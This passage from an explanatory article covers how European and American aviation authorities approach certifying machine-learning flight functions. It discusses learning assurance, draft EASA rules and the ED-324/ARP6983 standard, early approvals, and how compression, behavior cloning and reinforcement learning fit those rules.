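5. Convert the network into software for the aircraft's computer, and show that its performance has survived the conversion.
6. Test it as part of the complete system.

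Step 5 matters because developers usually train networks on powerful computers with software that isn't suitable for aircraft, and even a small rounding difference can change an advisory. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) covers this step for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Earlier work on the estimator had followed EASA's guidance without setting out detailed requirements for the network and its data processing. The developers needed to write those requirements to verify the onboard version, even though the network had learned from data.

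The operational design domain partly replaces traceability, the link between requirements and code. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance, reports that EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. Although developers can't show which rule produced an output, they can show that the input was within the conditions they had prepared for.

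### Confidence in a process

EASA defines learning assurance as the planned actions that show, "at an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The definition also requires the network to meet its requirements at a specified level of performance. This is much weaker than a proof covering every permitted starting state.

Suppose a network copies a collision avoidance table, and developers test it on 100,000 states drawn at random from those that aircraft pass through when they follow the table. The network gives the right advisory every time. By the rule of three, its error rate on such states is below 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Over an encounter with 60 decisions, the chance of at least one wrong advisory is then at most 0.18%. This generalisation bound doesn't limit the harm that a wrong advisory could do, or the errors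 that could follow once the aircraft has left the table's path. Developers also couldn't realistically run enough of these tests to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours.

A faulty network can also have flawless paperwork. The scooter network with the faulty strip could have been trained on complete, correctly labeled data in a carefully recorded run, and it would still meet a requirement that limits only the average error.

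*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set establishes correctness over a large input space. The paper gives this as a reason to research formal verification. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is considering both formal verification and monitoring of the network during operation as acceptable evidence. A proof about the network or a verified backup controller could therefore strengthen an application, although learning assurance, as defined, doesn't require either.

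It also remains unclear how developers should produce some of the required evidence. EASA managed a research project called MLEAP to find practical methods for showing that data are representative and that networks generalise and are robust. According to EASA, the project identified and assessed some methods and tools, and proposed a development procedure based on the W-shaped process.

### The European rules in December 2026

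EASA publishes concept papers, which tell applicants what it expects, and notices of proposed amendment, which are draft rules. The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are jointly writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which authorities could accept the way they accept DO-178C.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Kinds of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, published March 2024 | Mainly supervised, before deployment |
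| NPA 2025-07 | Draft rules, published November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, published June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft standard, due December 31, 2026 | Supervised, with frozen weights |
| Gap analysis for ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft report, due June 30, 2027 | Reinforcement learning |

EASA can make the concept papers binding for particular applicants, though they are not binding in general. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a "special condition", an extra requirement for designs that the existing rules don't adequately cover. It requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper.

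The draft rules, NPA 2025-07, respond to the European Union's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public could comment until March 2026 and that EASA had still not issued its responses in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

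Proposed Issue 03 adds Level 3, where the person responsible may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until August 12. According to mefby, the paper states that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". The proposal would also lower the required assurance by one level for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, except where a failure would be most catastrophic. Average benefit is an uncertain basis for this reduction, because a system like ACAS Xu can help on average and still cause some collisions.

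The joint standard has been delayed. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the end of December. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA also plans to start with applications whose learned components are below level B.

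### The American approach

The FAA has not written general rules for learned functions. It prefers to decide what evidence it will accept for one application at a time, in a document called an issue paper, and to generalise later. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed once deployed, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and the FAA will start with the learned ones. The distinction depends on what happens after deployment, so it would not by itself exclude a controller that was trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen.

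The FAA is also concerned that ED-324/ARP6983 focuses on the development process rather than the finished network. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics and then show that the deployed system meets them. These characteristics include the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

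This is closer to what someone judging a controller needs to know, because a well-run process can still produce a bad network. But expected error is an average, and these characteristics describe only the network's outputs, so the aircraft's wider safety assessment still has to cover the closed loop.

Some in the industry think the novelty is overstated. "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance," a speaker named Ford says in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, arguing that developers should verify a function by its behavior and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a network. That may well be enough for a function with few inputs and a low assurance level. But nobody can check a camera-based controller's behavior in more than a tiny fraction of possible situations, so how it was built also matters.

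*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024. It still describes uncertainty about how to approve machine learning for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

### First applications

The clearest American precedent is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins described the network, its operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this kind of evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

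Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as a demonstration that authorities can approve learned functions under existing procedures. It is a precedent for a small advisory function. The agreement settles what evidence to provide, and a pilot can still reject a mistaken recommendation.

European approvals have taken longer than developers hoped. The Swiss company Daedalean once planned to get level C approval in 2023 for a traffic detection system, which helps a pilot notice other aircraft, and level B approval in 2024 for a system that directly controls the aircraft in an emergency landing. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later gave early 2025 as the expected approval date for the traffic detection system. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first approvals by the end of 2025. As of early December 2026,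 EASA does not appear to have announced approval of any learned flight function.

Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* also names runway overrun warning systems among the AI systems likely to be certified first. Some overrun warning systems do not use machine learning, however. Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) reports that EASA approved one in July, and describes it as an energy-based system that calculates landing performance.

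All of these early candidates inform or advise a pilot, except Daedalean's plan for emergency landings. But EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, warns that simply including a person "is not enough" and that people may trust a system too much or too little.

### Consequences for the three training routes

None of these documents ranks the three ways of training a controller, but their scope suggests an order.

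Compression probably fits the first rules best. It is supervised learning, the table supplies a label for every grid point, and the operating domain is known in advance. Developers can compare the network with the whole table and use verification software between the grid points. The Collins function seems to fit the rules too, since its network replaces an existing algorithm. Compression doesn't guarantee that the labels are safe, though, because the ACAS Xu table has no safety proof. A collision avoidance network for an unmanned aircraft may also fall outside the first rules, because it would be at Level 3 if it acted without a person overseeing it.

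Behavior cloning is also supervised learning, but its training data are harder to defend. EASA wants data that represent the operating conditions, so an applicant would need to show that the recordings include recoveries from the cloned controller's mistakes, perhaps collected using DAgger or added noise.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the first version of the joint standard or NPA 2025-07. The controller generates its own data during training, so an auditor has no fixed set of correct answers to inspect. Equivalent evidence would presumably have to show that the reward expresses the intended behavior, that the simulator matches the aircraft closely enough, and that exploration covered the dangerous parts of the operating domain. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 calls for correct, complete and representative "scenarios" as well as data, which may be a step toward such evidence.

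Developers could try to avoid the problem by training a controller with reinforcement learning and then using supervised learning to compress it into a second network. The second network might formally qualify because it would have a fixed data set and frozen weights. But its labels would be the first controller's actions, and to show that those actions are correct, the developers would still have to answer the same questions about the reward and the simulator.
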